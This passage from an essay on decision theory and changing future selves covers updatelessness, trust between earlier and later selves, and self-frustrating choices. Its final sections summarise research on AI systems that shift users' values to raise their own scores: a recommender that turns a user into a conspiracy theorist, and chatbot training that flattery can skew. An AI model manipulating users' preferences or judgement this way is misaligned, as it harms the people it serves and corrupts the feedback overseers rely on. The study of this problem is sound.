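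Omega comes back every week and asks again, always about the same toss. If the deal was good in the first week, it is just as good in the hundredth, so the updateless chooser keeps paying. By then she has given up $10,000 for a self who would exist only if the coin had landed heads. Many people who would pay once start to feel foolish when they have to keep paying. Ana would be in a similar position if, as a mother of 35, she still gave up part of the inheritance each year for the recruit she might have been.

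Demski considers a condition he calls *eventual learning*. At any time the chooser may ignore her most recent evidence, but each piece of evidence must eventually count. If she ignored only the last two years of evidence, she would pay Omega for about two years and then stop. Demski wants to show that someone who never updates may be unable to learn at all, though he doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning. Suppose she started out thinking she was as likely to be born in a world of lizards as on Earth, and that the lizards reward people for *not* being updateless. She might then refuse to pay Omega throughout her life on Earth because of the reward she would get in the lizard world. Anyone who starts with a wide range of beliefs will give some weight to many odd possibilities like this.

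A critic in the essay replies that a chooser who updates will want to bind herself in advance, so updating undermines itself. Demski answers that this is persuasive only if she trusts the beliefs she started with. He also suggests that a bargain between the branches might allow some payments without allowing them forever, although in the simple case the self who pays gets nothing in return. (His later *Geometric UDT* develops the bargaining idea.)

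Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, allows a narrower kind of revision. It is about AI systems that commit themselves early and later become aware of possibilities they had never considered, which is different from having been uncertain about them. They propose that when an agent's awareness grows, it should revise its starting beliefs to include the new possibility and then use the revised beliefs to re-evaluate its plan.

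The proposal distinguishes two discoveries that Ana might make at 35. If she has become a parent, she has learned which of her foreseen selves she is, and her plan already covers that. If she has moved abroad and has family on two continents, she is living a life she never imagined at 25. This emigrant self rates travel at 10 and the other two uses at 0. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the original three selves, the house led travel by 6.2 to 3.6. If Ana decides that she should have given the emigrant a credence of 0.4 and reduced the others in proportion, travel scores 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.16 and the house scores 0.6 × 6.2 = 3.72.

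The 0.4 is the weak point, because Ana now knows that she emigrated and will be tempted to think that it was always likely. She could instead find out how often people in her position at 25 move abroad. If one in twenty do, the house still wins by 5.89 to 3.92. An updateless chooser, open-minded or not, would then have to buy the house, though an emigrant with no use for one may find that hard to accept.

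### Trust between earlier and later selves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines what it is for one self to leave a decision to another. It calls an agent at the time of a single decision an *agent-moment*. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, so Ana at 25 might trust the recruit to choose between a house and travel, yet still want to stop her from giving money to the group. Fernando doesn't trust his retired self with his pension, so he likes an offer he can't reverse.

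Inconsistent weights therefore lead people to distrust their own later choices. Together, the patient and impatient selves value waiting for the 13.5 at 7.155 and taking the 10 in a year at 7, so they would give up as much as 0.155 in value today to prevent themselves from choosing next year. Similarly, the procrastinator would pay someone to lock up her games tonight.

Demski and colleagues study when an agent would not want to modify itself. Their simplest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself.

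Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because it involves only one decision, so there is no later self for the earlier one to trust. An agent that makes each choice separately can run into problems that a single overall choice avoids. In one of their examples, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it should press red too, and may end up with only $5. The theorem for agents of this kind has to assume that such traps don't occur, which Demski and colleagues admit comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

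They favour the Vingean principle, on which trust must be possible even when the earlier self can't predict what the later one will do. This suits the ordinary case, because Ana at 25 can't list everything she might learn by 35, and if she could, she wouldn't need her older self's judgement. She has to choose whether to trust that self based on how it will make decisions. She could let herself rewrite the terms of the trust at 35 on condition that she has spent the previous few months sleeping normally and seeing old friends. This condition would be little trouble for the parent or the traveller, but the recruit would have to leave the group for a while before she could give it the money.

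## When the choice decides which selves will exist

However Ana divides her inheritance, her chances of becoming the parent, the traveller or the recruit stay the same. She can therefore decide which future selves get a vote before she looks at the options, just as a town draws up its list of voters before a vote on a new harbour. Aneri can't do this, because a future self who wants to be a police officer will exist only if she joins the police.

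Suppose Ana must also decide whether to settle on the coast or in the mountains. In one version of the case, she will grow attached to wherever she lives. If she moves to the coast, her later self will rate the coast at 10 and the mountains at 4. If she moves to the mountains, her later self will rate the mountains at 9 and the coast at 3. The choice is *self-endorsing* because her later self will prefer whichever place she picks. Hare and Hedden (2015) call such choices "self-reinforcing" in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*.

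In the other version, Ana will long for whichever place she gives up. Her later self will rate the place she picked at 3 and the other at 9. This choice is *self-frustrating*, like the decision whether to marry in Bykvist's example.

Ana now rates the coast at 4 and the mountains at 7. If all these numbers are on a common scale, her decision depends on whom she counts:

| Whose ratings count | Self-endorsing choice | Self-frustrating choice |
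|---|---|---|
| Present self only | Mountains, 7 to 4 | Mountains, 7 to 4 |
| Both possible future selves | Tie, 13 to 13 | Tie, 12 to 12 |
| Only the future self who will exist | Coast, 10 to 9 | Tie, 3 to 3 |
| Present self and the future self who will exist, averaged | Mountains, 8 to 7 | Mountains, 5 to 3.5 |

The third row scores each place by the ratings of the self who would live there. If Ana instead tries to do whatever her actual future self will prefer, she gets no guidance, because either choice will turn out to be right in the self-endorsing case and wrong in the self-frustrating case. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes the general form of the self-frustrating case, in which choosing any option violates the standard that guides the choice. He compares it to paradoxes about truth.

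The second row gives both possible selves equal weight. Weighting them by probability solved the problem of near-copies, but here the probabilities depend on what Ana decides. Let *p* be her credence that she will choose the coast. In the self-endorsing case the totals are:

- Coast: 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p
- Mountains: 4p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 5p

The coast has the higher total if *p* is above one half and the mountains do if it is below, so Ana should do whatever she expects to do. In the self-frustrating case, the totals are 9 − 6*p* for the coast and 3 + 6*p* for the mountains, so she should do whatever she expects *not* to do. Hare and Hedden use the term *decision dependence* for the fact that what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, can depend on what she believes she will do. This is awkward for someone who is still deciding, because her prediction of her own choice hardly seems a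 reason for making it.

### Being glad afterwards

In the self-endorsing case, Ana can truthfully say of either place that if she moves there, she will be glad she did. Harman criticised this reasoning, and Pettigrew tries to find the mistake in it. He argues that being glad of an option can't make it mandatory, because the person might be just as glad of the alternative. For example, to show that she must go for a run tonight, someone would have to add that she would regret staying in to watch a film. Pettigrew also denies that being glad of an option is enough to make it permissible.

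The reasoning relies on one later self's ratings of two outcomes. If Ana lived on the coast, she would rate it at 10 and the mountains at 4. But the 4 is irrelevant to her decision, because the self who gives it won't exist if she lives in the mountains. Pettigrew thinks she should instead compare the coast self's 10 for the coast with the mountain self's 9 for the mountains, and include her present ratings as well.

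He illustrates this with a man choosing between a bleak book and a frothy one. Whichever he reads, he will get caught up in it and prefer having read it. The frothy book will lift his spirits, so he will rate having read it highly. The bleak one will depress him so much that he will give it a low rating and the frothy one a lower rating still. If he has no preference now, he should read the frothy book, even though he would be glad to have read the bleak one if he chose it. Deborah's case differs only in that she would love either child equally, so her present preference for a child without the illness decides the matter.

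Harman accepts the reasoning in the case of going for a run. Pettigrew thinks it fails there too, unless we add that the run would leave the person more satisfied than the film would, and that she doesn't now prefer the film.

His view also permits choices that a person is certain to wish had turned out differently. Suppose a laboratory offers a man two menus. The first starts with a pill that will make him love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, rating sorbet at 8 and chocolate at 9, and then serves sorbet. The second starts with a pill that will make him hate both, rating sorbet at 1 and chocolate at 2, and then serves chocolate. He will prefer chocolate whichever menu he takes, but the first menu is plainly better, because he will rate the dessert he gets at 8 instead of 2. While he eats the sorbet he may wish it were chocolate, but he has no reason to think he chose the wrong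 menu.

Pettigrew treats self-frustrating choices the same way. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the novel too poor to have been worth the trouble. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing what she would consider a good book. Suppose she now rates writing at 8 and not writing at 5. If she writes, her later self will rate having written at 3 and not having written at 6. If she doesn't, her ratings won't change. With equal weights for her present and later selves, writing scores (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 and not writing scores (5 + 5)/2 = 5. So she should write the book, though she would regret either choice.

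This seems right about the desserts, but Pettigrew's comparison requires more information than the reasoning it replaces. Ana can know that she will be glad from the coast self's ratings alone, but she needs a common zero as well as a common unit to compare that self's 10 with the mountain self's 9, as Aneri did when comparing her two jobs.

A self created by a choice may make choices of her own. The social media user in Pettigrew's example wants five minutes online but can foresee that she will stay for thirty if she logs on. She would rather spend no time online than thirty minutes, so if she is a *sophisticated* chooser, she doesn't log on. If she is a *resolute* chooser, she plans to log off after five minutes and keeps to the plan. Pettigrew objects that resolute choice leaves no room for new preferences, because as soon as someone could plan her whole life, she would have to follow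 that plan for the rest of it.

### Decision theories as voting rules

A choice can also create selves who share values but have different beliefs, because what someone chooses may be evidence about what she is like. Suppose a gene causes both migraines and a tendency to eat chocolate, but chocolate itself is harmless. A woman rates an evening without a migraine at 10 and an evening with one at 0, and chocolate adds 1 to either. Anyone with the gene will have a migraine tonight, and nobody else will. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.8 if she eats chocolate and 0.2 if she doesn't.

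An option's expected utility depends on her credences supposing that she takes it, and there are two main ways to understand "supposing". In *evidential decision theory*, she asks how likely each outcome is given the news that she has taken the option. In *causal decision theory*, she asks what taking the option would bring about, so she ignores any evidence it provides about facts it can't affect. Kment says in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that some examples support each theory.

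Wedgwood proposes a third theory in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. He wanted to stay close to causal decision theory while avoiding some counterexamples by Andy Egan. His theory scores an outcome by how far it exceeds a *benchmark* for the same circumstances, which we can take to be the average of the available options. The chooser then weights these scores by the credences she would have after choosing.

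Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, reinterprets these theories as voting rules, with the chooser's possible future selves as the voters. The woman has two such selves, one who has chosen to eat the chocolate and one who has chosen to abstain:

| Possible future self | Rating for eating | Rating for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Eats | 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
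| Abstains | 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Let U_b(a) be the rating that the self who has chosen *b* gives to option *a*, and P(b) the woman's present credence that she will choose *b*. The three theories then score each option like this:

- Evidential: U_a(a)
- Causal: Σ P(b) × U_b(a), summed over every option b
- Benchmark: U_a(a) − the average of U_a(b) over every option b

The evidential score uses only the self who would have chosen the option. The causal score uses every possible self, weighted by how likely the chooser is to become her. This gives the usual causal expected utility, because the woman's present credence that she has the gene is an average of the credences she would have after each choice. The benchmark score measures how much better an option is than the average option, as judged by the self who has chosen it.

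Evidential decision theory scores eating at 3 and abstaining at 8, so it recommends that the woman abstain. But abstaining won't change her genes, and both possible selves prefer eating by 1 point, so causal decision theory favours eating by 1 point whatever the weights. Benchmark theory also favours eating, which scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while abstaining scores 8 − 8.5 = −0.5. Briggs holds that causal and benchmark theory seem to get medical cases like this right and that evidential theory seems to get them wrong.

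Causal decision theory has trouble with cases like Egan's. Suppose a man can press a button that will cancel every reckless driver's licence. He rates doing nothing at 7, pressing at 10 if he is a careful driver, and pressing at 0 if he is reckless. He thinks pressing is what a reckless driver would do, so his credence that he is reckless is 0.9 if he presses and 0.1 if he doesn't. The self who has pressed therefore rates pressing at 1, and the self who hasn't rates it at 9. Both rate doing nothing at 7. If *p* is his credence that he will press, pressing has a causal score of 9 − 8*p*, which is higher than the 7 for doing nothing whenever *p* is below a quarter.

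A man who is almost sure he won't press the button should therefore press it, but once he decides to, he has strong evidence that he will lose his own licence. This is a self-frustrating choice in which his beliefs change but his values stay the same. Both other theories favour not pressing. Doing nothing scores 7 and pressing scores 1 on the evidential theory, and the corresponding benchmark scores are −1 and −3.

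Benchmark theory fails in a different kind of case. Suppose a patient can take one of three drugs, and the value of each depends on whether she has a certain gene. Her choice is evidence about the gene but can't affect it.

| Drug | Value with the gene | Value without it | Credence in the gene if she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 0.2 |
| C | 11 | −22 | 0.5 |

Every possible self ranks A first, and evidential and causal theory both favour it. With only A and B available, benchmark theory also favours A, by 3.8 to −0.2. Adding C changes the benchmark to 7 with the gene and 0 without it. A now scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, while B scores 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 12 = 8.2. Under benchmark theory, the patient should therefore take B once C is available, even though none of her selves would choose C.

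*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* objects to the theory on these grounds. Wedgwood replies that we should leave "insane" options out of the benchmark, such as those that another option dominates and those the chooser is certain she won't take. But no drug here is at least as good as another in both circumstances and better in one, so dominance doesn't exclude C. The patient may also not be certain that she won't take C.

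Briggs concludes that no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader explained that Briggs sets out two conditions for an adequate theory and proves that no theory can meet both. Because the proof uses only how the selves rank the options, another reader wondered whether using strengths of preference would avoid the result, as it does with Arrow's theorem. The first reader replied that it would not, because the result also applies to theories that use numerical ratings. The result doesn't establish which theory is best.

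The conflict may rarely arise in practice. Briggs appeals to the *tickle defence*, the claim that a chooser can usually detect whatever is influencing her. If the gene works by causing a craving, the woman can notice the craving before she decides. Suppose noticing it raises her credence that she has the gene to 0.8, and eating gives her no further evidence. Both possible selves then rate eating at 3 and abstaining at 2, so she should eat according to all three theories. Briggs thinks most decisions resemble a vote in which everyone has the same preferences.

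Simon Huttegger tried to extend this agreement and reconcile evidential and causal theory by modelling how a chooser revises her beliefs as she deliberates. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that he needs further, questionable assumptions to do this in the Death in Damascus case, where a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will go to and is waiting for him there. Going to either city is then evidence that he should have gone to the other. *Tournament Decision Theory* proposes a new rule, partly to deal with decision dependence. It compares every pair of options and picks a winner from the overall results.

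The woman with the chocolate and the man with the dessert menus each have possible future selves who all prefer the same option. Scoring each option by the self who would exist if it were chosen goes against that shared preference. This seems right for the man, because the first pill would make him enjoy his dessert more, but wrong for the woman, because the abstaining self's 8 reflects good news that abstaining did not cause. A chooser can respect both judgements by counting only the changes in herself that her choice would cause.

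### Selves who are easy to please

Richard Jeffrey's slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen." A reader in the same discussion calls this a bad rule because it implies that you should take methamphetamine. Another replies that Briggs is mainly concerned with choices that change beliefs. That reply defends Briggs's argument, but the objection still applies to anyone who uses the slogan for choices that change values.

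Anyone who scores options by how their later self will rate them has a reason to become someone who is easily pleased. Suppose a third place, a village, gives newcomers a drug that makes them rate living there at 10. In the self-frustrating case, Ana's later self would rate the coast or the mountains at only 3, so if she counts only the self who will exist, she should move to the village. Averaging her present and later ratings also favors the village over the mountains, by 5.5 to 5, even if she now rates the village at 1.

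The benchmark method has a different weakness. It rewards a chooser for creating selves who dislike the alternatives. With two options, a self who rates her own option at 5 and the other at 0 gives that option a margin of 2.5. A self who rates them at 10 and 9 gives a margin of only 0.5, although she is far happier with what she has. Ana could use the tests for manipulated values to exclude the drugged villager, but the exclusion would then come from those tests and not from the scoring rule.

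People have limited power to change themselves in this way, but someone who profits from their approval may have more power to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that serve a user and can also change what the user wants. In its model, the user scores each of the system's actions, and the scores depend on the user's state of mind. The system's actions can change that state of mind, so the same action may get different scores at different times.

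Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a theorist. Bob the theorist always wants to see them, even if he stops being a theorist. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, it loses 100 points the first time it shows him a theory and gains 100 each time after that. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore always convert him.

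Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible states of mind, assuming that events are predictable and the change is permanent. A system that scores moment by moment and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if doing so allows a higher long-run average score than the system could get without it. The system loses only a limited number of points by changing the person, while the extra points keep accumulating.

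They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count. The table describes what each one does if Bob starts with his original values:

| Rule | Whose scores count | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His self at each moment | Becomes a theorist if the system plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards creating satisfied selves |
| Final | His last self, for every moment | Becomes a theorist even in one step | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
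| Initial | His first self, for every moment | Left alone | Can lock in his starting values |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have been if the system had done nothing | Left alone | Gives up on helping him improve his values further |
| Constrained real-time | His self at each moment, but the system may not alter how his values develop | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | His present self, for the next step only | Left alone | Limits what the system can do and misses later harm |
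| Privileged | One self chosen as correct | Depends on which self | Someone has to choose that self |
| Unanimous improvement | Every self he could become | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

Using Bob's initial values works only because he starts with the right ones. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracies. If something else then restores the values he held before he became a theorist, the system will turn him back into one, because it still uses the scores he gave at the start.

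This rule doesn't always keep people as they are, either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. A system that uses his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates his life at −10 at every step. The natural-shifts rule has the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition.

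Shortening the period over which a system plans does not always help. Clickbait gets a reader's attention immediately but makes them trust later recommendations less, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. However, a longer period gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so.

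Their own proposal, which they call ParetoUD, is the last rule in the table. Let π be a plan for the system, π₀ the plan of doing nothing, and EU(π | θ) the expected total score of π as judged by the self with state of mind θ. The system may follow π only if:

EU(π | θ) ≥ EU(π₀ | θ), for every state of mind θ the person could reach

The rule picks a Pareto-optimal plan from those that pass. It permits influence that every self would welcome or at least not mind. For example, a student's earlier and later selves might both welcome good teaching. It is the only one of the eight rules that never leaves any self worse off, by that self's own scores, than if the system had done nothing.

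The drawback is that every reachable self can veto an action. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. The theorist has a veto even if Bob could become a theorist only through the system's interference, so the rule might stop the system from warning him about conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same scores can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose the system could persuade a reluctant man to take up exercise, which he would then come to love. A rule based only on the scores has to treat him exactly like Bob.

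They conclude that all eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The examples are simple and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the system knows how the person's values change, and that doing nothing is a clear option. The rules fail even under these assumptions, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Having to learn those facts would make the problem harder.

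Carroll and colleagues see signs of the problem in systems already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks resemble the real-time rule, since users click on what they want at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final rule, because people judge a response after reading it, when flattery may already have affected their judgement. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, because people often help friends whose values are changing without a general theory of how to do it.

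If Ana applied the unanimous rule to her own self-endorsing choice, she would have to stay wherever she already lived. She couldn't move from the coast to the mountains, even though she now prefers them, because the coast self would object. The mountain self would likewise object to a move to the coast.
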